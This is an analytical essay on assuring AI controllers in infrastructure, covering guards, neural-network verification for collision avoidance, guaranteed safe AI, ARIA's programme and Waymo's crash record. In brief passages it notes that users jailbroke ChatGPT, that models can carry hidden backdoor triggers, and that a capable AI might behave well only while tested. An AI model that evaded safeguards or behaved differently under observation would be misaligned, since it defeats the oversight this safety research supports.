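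A grid operator could let an agent based on a large language model control voltage settings on a power grid, with conventional software as the guard. Before each change, the software would use a model of the network to calculate the resulting voltages and power flows, and reject the change if any of them exceeded its limit. Checking a proposed setting is a standard calculation, even though finding a good one might require a long search.

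Suppose the agent can also adjust protection relays, the devices that disconnect a line when its current gets too high. It lowers one relay's setting from 1,200 to 1,000 amperes, which the manufacturer allows. The line is carrying 600 amperes, so nothing happens. Three months later, a storm disables a neighbouring line and the current rises to 1,100 amperes. The relay disconnects the line, even though it could have carried the load, and the current moves to other lines, which may disconnect too.

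A guard monitoring the state of the grid would have detected nothing wrong on the day the agent changed the relay setting. Once lines start to disconnect, it may be too late to restore the old setting. Engineers could add a rule requiring every relay to tolerate the current that would follow the loss of any neighbouring line. But they would have to anticipate this hazard, as well as those in maintenance schedules, alarm settings and everything else the agent could change.

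Bloomfield and Rushby see a similar difficulty in agents that do office work such as programming, where it is not easy to specify a correct result or check for one. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the difficulty in cloud computing, where an agent's change can be valid and authorised but still unsafe. The paper proposes having a panel of other AI models judge each change, but such a panel is not a verified guard.

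Supporters of guards have a good reply, which is that the operator can give the agent less authority. The agent could change voltages, for which engineers have a guard, but only recommend relay settings. This makes the agent less useful, but it keeps the safety argument as simple as the one for the tank. The operator could allow new kinds of command as engineers write and verify a check for each.

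### Attempts in 2026 to extend the method

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use guards with foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. The foundation model would help turn camera images and other data into a symbolic world model, an explicit description of objects, their positions and their relationships, but it would not control the equipment directly. Conventional software could then apply rules to this description, and a Simplex system would supervise the equipment while it runs.

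In a car, the description might list a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, with a two-metre margin of error. A contract would state the conditions in which the estimate should be reliable, such as daylight and a clean lens. When those conditions aren't met, the perception system would have to report "unknown", and the guard could slow the car. Reporting "unknown" is better than passing on a confident guess, but the guard would still miss a pedestrian the perception system had left out of the description. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that errors in perception carry over into the world model. Their paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't show that the full arrangement works.

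The company MSBAI has built a system with a similar division of authority. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe learned models that propose actions, a rules engine that checks each important action against hard limits, and a validated physics calculation that makes the final decision. They reject a learned model's own confidence as a safety check because the model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never encountered. They also think large language models should not automate consequential safety decisions, though the models can help people state what they want and review evidence.

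The company's results mostly concern usefulness. On simulations of airflow around unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the share that reached a stable solution rose from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent over 100 cases. A failed simulation only wastes computer time, so this result is weak evidence of how well the system would protect a physical plant. Grosvenor and colleagues intend to extend GURU to small nuclear reactors, but several of the mechanisms needed there are still research targets.

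They also claim that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern". But the sources they list include a proposed rule, a review of gaps in existing rules and an unfinished standard, and they concede that these do not form a single certification system.

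## The case for proving the AI's own behaviour

A guard has to allow for the worst command the AI might give, even if the AI would never give it, and for some tasks, such as driving, engineers have no simple guard. Supporters of proof instead want the AI's developer to show, before anyone uses it, that its outputs meet a specification for every input in a stated range.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this is often feasible for learned behaviour, and the proofs so far are for small neural networks. In 2024, a group of well-known AI researchers nevertheless proposed extending the approach to advanced AI, and a British government agency has been funding work on the idea.

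### A proof for three neurons

Suppose a very small neural network decides how fast a tank's inlet valve should move. The target level is 8 metres, and the valve should move faster when the level is further from the target. The network has two hidden neurons, A and B, and an output neuron that gives the speed in per cent of the valve's travel per minute:

A = max(0, 8 − level)

B = max(0, level − 8)

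speed = 10 × A + 10 × B.

Neurons of this common type, called rectified linear units or ReLUs, put out zero until their input becomes positive.

A valve that moves too fast can send a pressure surge through the pipe, so the engineers want to prove that its speed never exceeds 15 per cent a minute while the level is between 7 and 9 metres. The range of levels is the input region, and the speed limit is the property. Testing alone can't prove the property, because the range contains infinitely many levels and each test covers only one.

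The cheapest method of proof uses interval bounds. It works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have, then uses those ranges to bound the next neuron. Between 7 and 9 metres, the quantity 8 − level runs from 1 to −1, so A lies between 0 and 1. B also lies between 0 and 1. The speed is therefore at most

10 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 20 per cent a minute.

That is above 15, so the method can't prove that the network stays within the limit, even though it does. A reaches 1 only when the level is 7 metres, and B is then zero. Interval bounds leave out this connection, so they include the impossible case where both neurons peak together. They never miss a violation, but they can fail to prove a property that is true.

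An exact method checks two cases separately. If the level is 8 metres or less, B is zero and the speed is 10 × (8 − level), which is at most 10. If the level is 8 metres or more, A is zero and the speed is again at most 10. These cases cover the whole region, so the property holds. If training had given B a weight of 20 instead of 10, the speed would have reached 20 at 9 metres, and the engineers would have had a counterexample to study.

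The number of cases can double with every neuron that is sometimes zero and sometimes positive. Two such neurons allow four combinations, 10 allow 1,024, and 300 allow about 2 × 10^90. Practical tools combine quickly computed bounds with splitting and can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but in the worst case the computing time still grows exponentially.

### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

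Researchers have tried these methods on aircraft collision avoidance. When two aircraft come too close, the TCAS II system tells the pilots to climb or descend, but it often raises false alarms. Its planned successor, ACAS X, uses a table that engineers calculate in advance. For each situation, the table scores every possible advisory, and the system issues the one with the highest score. ACAS Xa advises pilots to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns.

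*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw calculation of the table at hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB (about 4.3 GB) of memory, but the latest variants of one flight management computer have only 512 MB. Since 2016, researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less space. A mistake in this compression could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

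In 2017, a team including Guy Katz and Clark Barrett published Reluplex, the first solver of its kind designed for deep neural networks. It searches a region of inputs for a violation of a given property, and proves the property if it can show that no violation exists. According to Christensen and colleagues, the team used Reluplex to check early ACAS Xu networks against ten properties about avoiding other aircraft. One such property might be that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

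This work showed that engineers could prove useful properties of small networks. But computing time grew exponentially with network size, so in practice the method could only cover limited regions of the input space. Other researchers then developed faster methods that calculate the set of outputs a network can reach. In a 2023 comparison on collision avoidance, no tool could both handle large problems and always reach a definite answer.

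A network could also satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in a situation that none of them covers. In 2021, another team tried to show that a network agreed with the whole table. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and ran a fast bounding tool on each one, then used slower solvers where the fast tool gave no definite result. If the tools could not confirm agreement in a box, the team stored the table's answer for it. The check covered only part of the problem, because the team fixed the speed of each aircraft and considered only the moment of closest approach.

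### How a Safety Net stores the network's mistakes

The team called its combination of a network and stored answers a Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues, who all work at the German Aerospace Center's Institute for AI Safety and Security, have now published a version that other researchers can reproduce. It replaces the search through boxes with something simpler:

1. Engineers take the original table, which lists the right advisory at each point of a grid of situations, and train a network on all of it.
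2. They run the trained network on every grid point and compare its answer with the table's.
3. They put every input that the network gets wrong into a small lookup table, together with the right answer.
4. In flight, the system rounds the measured situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the lookup table, it uses the stored answer, and otherwise it uses the network's.

Unlike in ordinary machine learning, the engineers keep no test data aside, because they want the network to memorise the table and they check it on every input it will ever receive. The network and lookup table together therefore match the original table at every grid point, however badly the training went, though a worse network needs a bigger lookup table.

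Christensen and colleagues tried the idea on two open-source systems that imitate early prototypes of ACAS X, one for turning (HCAS) and one for climbing and descending (VCAS). They trained networks of many shapes and found that three to five layers of about 50 to 100 neurons usually worked best. The final versions came out as follows:

| | HCAS (turning) | VCAS (climbing and descending) |
|---|---|---|
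| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden neurons in each | 300 | 500 |
| Grid points for each | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement with the original table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both totals would fit in 512 MB. On a desktop computer, each system answered in under 50 millionths of a second on average, while ACAS X needs about one answer a second.

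Compared with the 4 GiB table, the memory falls by a factor of about 860 for turning and 18 for climbing and descending. These factors overstate the saving, because the 4 GiB table belongs to ACAS X itself and the networks cover much smaller stand-ins. HCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, or about 120 knots, whereas the standards for the real system go up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues explicitly warn against reading their figures as a size estimate for certified ACAS X.

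Christensen and colleagues calculate that a grid for the full ACAS Xa would have about 130 million points for each network, 32 times as many as VCAS. If the networks made mistakes at the same rate as those for VCAS, a rough estimate is that the stored corrections alone would take about 7 GiB. They also describe a more compact way to store the corrections, which they expect to cut the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. Scaled up in the same way, that would still be around 600 MiB, slightly more memory than the flight computer has.

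Even for the stand-ins, it isn't clear that the network is worth using. A Safety Net keeps only the winning advisory at each grid point and discards the scores. A plain list of those advisories, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in both cases less than the Safety Net as built. The compact format would be smaller than the list for VCAS but not for HCAS, where the networks alone take up more than 3 MiB. The study shows convincingly how to make a compressed table exact, but its evidence that a neural network is the best way to compress the table is much weaker.

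### What happens between the grid points

The guarantee of 100 per cent agreement holds only at the grid points. The HCAS grid has no distances between 5,000 and 7,000 feet, and its bearings are 9 degrees apart. An aircraft 5,900 feet away would get the table's advisory for 5,000 feet. The original system would blend the scores from the surrounding grid points and might give a different advisory.

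Rounding may often be harmless, since the right advisory at 5,000 feet is probably also right at 5,900. It is more of a problem at boundaries, such as where the best advice changes from a left turn to a right turn. The 2021 team proved agreement over continuous regions, although for a narrower set of situations. Christensen and colleagues leave proving this for their own system to future work.

They argue that checking every grid point would satisfy several of EASA's objectives for learned components, which are hard to meet with ordinary test sets. That seems right, but the method would work for few learned components. It requires a known right answer for every input, and few enough inputs to check them all. The network that finds a runway in a camera image meets neither condition. Even a grey picture of 8 by 8 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has about 10^154 possible versions, and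 nobody has a table of where the runway is in each of them.

Collision avoidance is unusual because the network only copies a table that engineers already had. If flight computers had enough memory, engineers could use the table instead of the network.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The properties so far concern a network's outputs. But the owner of a tank cares whether the tank overflows, and that also depends on how the tank responds to the network's commands. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a way to prove things about such outcomes. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett from the Reluplex team.

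The approach has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or at least a reliable limit on the probability that it fails to.

For the solvent tank, with its floor area of 50 square metres, the world model could be a single equation:

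next level = level + (inflow − outflow) / 50,

where the AI sets the inflow once a minute, in cubic metres a minute. The engineers know that the outflow is never negative and that the pump delivers at most 6 cubic metres a minute. The specification is that the level never passes 9.5 metres.

If the outflow stops completely, the next level is level + inflow / 50. This stays at or below 9.5 metres as long as

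inflow ≤ 50 × (9.5 − level).

At 9.4 metres, for instance, the AI may command at most 5 cubic metres a minute, and at 9.5 metres it must command none. Below 9.38 metres, the pump can't break the rule even at full power. The verifier therefore only has to check the network's output for levels between 9.38 and 9.5 metres, with every possible value of the other inputs. If the network passes, a tank that starts below the limit will still be within it after each following minute, as long as the model of the tank is accurate.

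The world model turns a question about overflowing into one about the network's output, the kind of question neural-network verifiers can handle. It also shrinks the region they need to search, because the network's behaviour below 9.38 metres doesn't matter to the proof. The network itself may be as complicated and poorly understood as before.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model, so it would fail if the model left out a second inlet. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions, and that with theirs the assumptions are at least written down.

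They accept weaker guarantees than a full proof, but not arbitrarily weak ones. They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated attempts to provoke failures are at levels 4 and 5. They consider guarantees strong from level 8, where the verifier can at least measure how much of the system's possible behaviour it hasn't covered yet. At level 9 the verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit is certain to hold within the model. At level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read.

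### Where the world model comes from

Engineers can write a world model by hand when the surroundings are well understood, as they do for some aircraft controllers. For more complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a readable program for experts to audit. They also suggest that a learning system could infer many candidate models from data and track how plausible each one is. The most ambitious option is a model proved to be a valid simplification of the laws of physics.

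Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that developers mostly build current world models to predict, and that operating limits and safety constraints often remain outside the model.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to describe a person by a set of things the person might do, and to require the proof to hold for all of them, which avoids having to predict what anyone will do. But the problem of the pedestrian at the kerb then returns, because if the set includes stepping into the road at any moment, a car can be proved safe only if it drives very slowly.

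Specifications get harder in much the same way. "The level never passes 9.5 metres" is easy to write down, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that control engineers routinely write specifications like it. "Never give harmful advice" is harder to specify, because people disagree about what counts as harm, and whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world. Infrastructure suits the method relatively well because so many of its limits are already numbers.

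### Why its supporters think testing is not enough

Testers try only some inputs, so they can miss a dangerous one. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, whose users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Some of the people trying to break a system may be better at finding its weaknesses than the testers were. A model can also contain a deliberately planted trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect.

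Test results also remain valid only if conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without help from its test driver, its failure rate in the same area is probably low. But other drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, and then the old figure no longer applies. A very capable AI could also notice that it was being tested and behave well only during the test.

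Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas the failure rate later fell below 0.4 per cent per decade, which they attribute to a better theoretical understanding. The comparison suits their proposal fairly well. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will stand is also giving a guarantee relative to a model, in that case a model of loads and materials. (Better steel and regular inspections presumably helped too.)

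How much of this matters for a plant depends on the AI. A small valve controller won't detect that it is being tested, but it can easily meet conditions its testers never tried, like the cold restart missing from the shutdown network's training data. All of these worries apply to a language-model agent with access to a power grid.

Dalrymple and colleagues include testing in a portfolio of methods, using those that need fewer resources now and adding stronger ones as they mature. They also want the finished system to watch for signs that the world model is wrong and to have a trustworthy backup, so their design would include a guard as well as a proof.

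### What a proof could do for a power grid

Dalrymple and colleagues single out power grids, water supply and nuclear plants as places where their approach could be particularly valuable. On a power grid, for example, supply has to match demand all the time, and operators keep extra power stations ready in case it doesn't. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts the cost of balancing the British grid at over £3 billion a year, and says operators are cautious partly because they lack a detailed picture of how close they are to a blackout.

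AI could coordinate large numbers of small devices near the edge of the grid. According to *SAGEflex*, a University of Oxford project description, centralised control would need too much computing and communication, so researchers have turned to reinforcement learning. Grid operators haven't adopted the results, because nobody could give them safety guarantees.

For such a controller, the world model might consist of the equations for power flow and a range of possible demand, weather and equipment failures. The specification could set limits on voltage, frequency and the current in each line. The verifier would have to show that the controller's decisions keep the grid within those limits for every combination in the range, including the sudden loss of a large power station. With such a proof, the operator might be able to keep fewer power stations in reserve.

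For now this is a proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues outline eight applications, including self-driving cars, household robots and the screening of DNA orders, and say roughly what the specification and world model would contain for each, but they don't supply a finished proof for any of them. Large language models are also far larger than the VCAS networks, with billions of weights rather than about 42,000 each, and Christensen and colleagues could check the VCAS networks completely only because the inputs formed a grid.

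### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to close this gap has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim as using advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

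The programme had strands for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In its call for the applications strand, ARIA (2024) said it wanted to challenge the claim that guaranteed safe AI would add no economic value beyond ordinary AI. By April 2025, nine British teams were part of this strand, according to the University of Oxford (2025), which had won funding for two projects.

Then, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled its plan to give £18 million to one organisation to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that new models from the leading companies kept exceeding his expectations. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme had meant to fund would arrive anyway, and that he would more likely than not have chosen no winner.

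According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems and moved the applications strand's main focus to cybersecurity. The nine existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and a few might get extensions. By late 2026, ARIA was backing eight new cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Dalrymple had become an adviser, and Nora Ammann had taken over as director.

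In *Safeguarded AI*, a new statement of the programme's aims from May 2026, Ammann gave both a political and a technical reason for the change. The original plan was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers, but she judged that timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme would instead use AI to make society's software and infrastructure more resilient, and the £18 million went into tools.

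These are sensible reactions to fast progress in AI, but they are bad news for anyone hoping for a proven grid controller soon. Energy grid balancing is still on the list of possible demonstrations, but the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then.

### What the programme has produced

Much of the funding has gone to foundational theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* pages list 22 theory projects, which are jointly meant to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA wants the result to be a single document about as long as a dissertation.

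SAILS, an applied project featured on ARIA's main page, works on the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses for the method. It is now working with companies to build and test tools. This is useful preparation and addresses where a world model could come from, but it isn't yet a proof about an AI that runs a system.

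Ammann writes that it may be infeasible to find a direct proof that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps the grid stable. She sees more promise in certificates. These are mathematical objects whose existence implies that the desired property holds, and they are hard to find but comparatively easy to check.

For a tank with a target level of 8 metres, the distance from the target could serve as a certificate. If the engineers can show that the network's commands always reduce this distance by at least a tenth each minute, the level must settle towards 8 metres, and they don't need to trace what the network will do hour by hour. For a grid with thousands of interacting parts, nobody can write down a suitable quantity by hand, so researchers train a second neural network to supply one. The verifier still has to confirm that the quantity falls from every relevant state, so part of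 the original difficulty remains, although Ammann expects checking the quantity to take far less work than finding it.

### Proofs about ordinary software

The programme's new focus has a stronger record. In HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, engineers used software with mathematically proven components, including the core of an operating system. Ammann reports that these components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. The software was conventional code, and the proofs took experts a great deal of work.

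ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work. An AI system writes the code and the proof, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. The AI can be unreliable, because the checker will reject a wrong proof. Dalrymple suggested starting with a proven firewall for the internet connections that have replaced dedicated wires in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA also says, in a recent funding call on its *Safeguarded AI* pages, that a separate team will attack each verified system. This is wise, because a proof covers only the kinds of attack that someone thought to include.

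The same method could produce controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the possibility of replacing a neural network with conventional software that an AI writes and a verifier can check. For the solvent tank, an AI might propose a page of ordinary code and a proof that the level stays below 9.5 metres. Engineers could read the code, and the plant would run no learned component, so even people who want to keep AI out of safety functions might accept it. The method would work less well for tasks such as recognising a pedestrian, where people turned to neural networks because nobody could write the code.

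## The case for judging AI by its record in service

Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, but driverless taxis already recognise pedestrians every day in several American cities. Supporters of the fourth position would judge these cars by how often they crash. They argue that people and conventional systems fail too, so an AI is safer if it fails less often than whatever it replaces in the same conditions, even if nobody can prove why. Doctors accept new drugs on much the same basis, since a large trial can show that a drug works before anyone fully understands how.

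### The cost of waiting

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety regulator, said that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. He asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect driverless cars. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the American policy research institute, set out to answer him. Their 2017 study compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer.

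Suppose cars that are 10 per cent safer do a tenth of all driving. They would save

35,200 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 352 lives a year,

so waiting ten years for better cars would cost about 3,500 lives. RAND's totals are much larger, because in its model the cars spread and keep improving. As Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reported, the early policy saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions that Kalra and Groves tried, and in the long term under all of them. Over 30 years, the gain could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

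The robotaxi company Waymo has made a similar estimate for its own fleet. In early 2026, when its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, Waymo calculated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, keeping the fleet off the road for a year would have led to about 46 more of these crashes.

Early deployment can also backfire. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) recall in *Rise of the machines* that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and that a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. The two crashes damaged public confidence enough to end both companies' programmes. A regulator who allows a barely better car might therefore delay a much better one.

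The argument is strongest where the existing system often kills people. Airliners have so few fatal accidents that replacing their current software with a learned component could save few lives and could easily make flying less safe. Where a learned controller would mainly save steam or electricity, the main loss from a year's delay is money.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the difference between its crashes and those that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The approximate counts below follow from those differences:

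| Crashes involving | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The ranges account for chance in Waymo's count but not for uncertainty in the human figure. The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary across a city, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower.

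Waymo chose these methods itself, although it has published them in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. Teoh and his co-authors at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison. They read the accounts of hundreds of driverless-car crashes and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, which was 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75). They had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile (68 to 89).

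The two analyses differ more on individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their benchmark covers the wider urban area and earlier years, and does not add unreported crashes or give extra weight to busy districts. The reduction in injury crashes is 90 per cent by Waymo's method and 76 per cent by theirs. For crashes of all severities there, they found a reduction of only 35 per cent. It is therefore fairly certain that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver, but how much less depends heavily on the comparison.

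Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over about 25 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was with people driving new cars.

### What critics say about the comparison

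The average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues caution that crashing less often than the average driver doesn't make a driverless car "safe". They also point out that 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, so fewer people could be hurt. This probably explains only a small part of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and they did so about 95 per cent less often in Waymo's own cars than in cars with human drivers.

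Professional drivers might be a tougher comparison. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have more crashes with serious injuries or deaths per mile than New York's taxis and hire cars. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects the claim. Waymo says no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers cover both mileage and crashes across a wide range of outcomes. If so, a fair comparison would be difficult for either side.

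Other companies' records are harder to judge. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data but can't show how often any company's cars crash. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reported that there was still no common yardstick for the companies' safety claims. Zipper's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) argued in January that nobody knew the answer. The IIHS study has since made that hard to maintain for Waymo, but Zipper is still right about its competitors.

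Before each release, Waymo tests the software against set criteria and makes a safety case. It then uses its record to check that this process works, not to decide whether a new version is safe enough. So the strongest record for the fourth position comes from a company that also requires a safety case before release.

### How long a failure-free record has to be

Suppose a controller fails at random, on average r times an hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

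e^(−r × T),

where e is about 2.718. When r × T is 3, this chance is about 5 per cent. So if a controller has run for T hours without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 3/T. For some of the rates that aviation tolerates, the hours add up as follows:

| Failure rate to show | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 units running constantly |
|---|---|---|
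| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | About 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | About 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | About 3,400 years |

A single failure during the trial raises the bound to about 4.7/T. The 100 units would then need to run for about six and a half months to support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that it would take far too long to confirm by testing that software meets the failure rates required of life-critical systems. Running several versions of a program at once does not solve the problem, because engineers would need equally long tests to show that the versions fail independently.

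In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly showed that if engineers begin with no opinion about a program's failure rate, a year without failure gives them only about an even chance of another.

Even Waymo's record is short by this measure. In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but average human drivers would have had only about one over that distance. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) also argues that Waymo has driven too few miles to support conclusions about deaths. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes, and doesn't report them separately.

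RAND's 10 per cent threshold would be extremely hard to apply to deaths. Researchers would need about 300 fatal crashes to tell a 10 per cent improvement from chance. At one fatal crash every 50 million miles, that would take 15 billion miles, or about 72 years at 4 million miles a week. A large improvement is much easier to establish, so a record of three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had 58 is already convincing. A regulator who judges by the record would have to wait for cars that are much better than human drivers, or accept weaker evidence.

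### What one chemical plant could learn

ENEOS Materials adopted the learned controller at its chemical plant partly because of a 35-day trial in which it ran the distillation column. The company had good evidence that the controller saved steam and kept the liquid level steady, because the plant's readings showed both hour after hour.

The trial was far too short to say much about rare failures. Thirty-five days is 840 hours, so even a trial with no dangerous failure would support only a rate below

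3 / 840 = 1 in 280 hours,

which is about 31 failures a year.

The plant's safety didn't depend on this figure, because the existing alarms and interlocks stayed in place. ENEOS could therefore judge the controller on how well it ran the column and rely on simpler equipment to prevent an accident. Other plants could copy this arrangement fairly easily. But this is a much weaker position than RAND's, because a driverless car has no separate interlock that can deal with every mistake.

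### When the software or the conditions change

The rule of 3/T assumes that the controller and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose the owner of 100 controllers installs new software every month. Each version runs for only about 73,000 hours in total across the controllers, so a month without failure supports a failure rate below about 1 in 24,000 hours. If every update restarts the count, the owner can never show a rate below 1 in 100,000 hours, however many years the controllers run.

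Restarting the count after each update may be too strict, since most updates change little and some remove faults. Waymo combines all its software versions in its main results, arguing that smaller groups would give weaker statistics and that recent versions account for most of the miles. This is a reasonable way to measure the whole programme's record, but the average could hide one bad release for some time, because a month at 4 million miles a week adds only about 17 million miles to 271 million.

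Freezing the software isn't a good solution for vehicles on the road. The National Academies point out that a system in an open world will keep meeting new things, such as an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, and that its developers must keep retraining it. These updates help keep the system safe, even though they weaken the record.

A record can lose its value even if the software never changes. Dietterich (2025) explains in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that machine learning's statistical guarantees hold only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A controller could have an excellent record because the conditions it handles badly are rare.

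Suppose a controller on a gas vessel fails once in a million hours of ordinary running, but once in 100 hours of restarting with very cold gas. At the first plant, cold restarts take up 1 hour in 10,000. The overall failure rate is

0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000002 an hour,

or 1 in 500,000 hours. At a plant in a colder region, where such restarts take up 1 hour in 100, the same controller fails about once in 10,000 hours. Its good record came from the first plant's weather. In the same way, Waymo's miles are no guide to driving in heavy snow, because the cities in its comparison hardly have any.

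Adding up the hours of many units can also exaggerate the evidence. If 100 controllers run on one power grid for four months, they log nearly 300,000 hours but cover only one season. A fault that appears only in a severe ice storm may stay hidden in all 100 and then affect them all in the same hour. Car crashes mostly happen one at a time, so adding up miles from different streets is more reliable than adding up hours from controllers that share a grid.

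### Ways to get evidence sooner

One reply from supporters of judging AI by its record is that developers can introduce an update in stages, so that a bad version does limited harm. Staging works well against common faults but gives much less protection against rare ones. Suppose an operator tries new software on 10 units for a month before installing it on 1,000. If the update causes a failure every 1,000 hours, the 10 units will probably fail about seven times in total, and the operator can withdraw it. If it causes a failure every 100,000 hours, the trial will probably show nothing, and the 1,000 units will then fail about seven times in their first month.

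Simulation can produce rare situations on demand. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging about deaths, for which the road record is too short to judge by. But they cover only the kinds of crash that people have already had, and the National Academies warn that a system can perform differently in the real world than in simulation.

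Near misses are more common than accidents, so they provide evidence sooner. Dietterich suggests that designers put a safety margin around each known hazard and record every time the system enters it. If 1 near miss in 100 leads to an accident, showing that near misses occur less than once in 100,000 hours would also show that accidents occur less than once in 10 million hours. The operator would need 300,000 hours of operation instead of 30 million.

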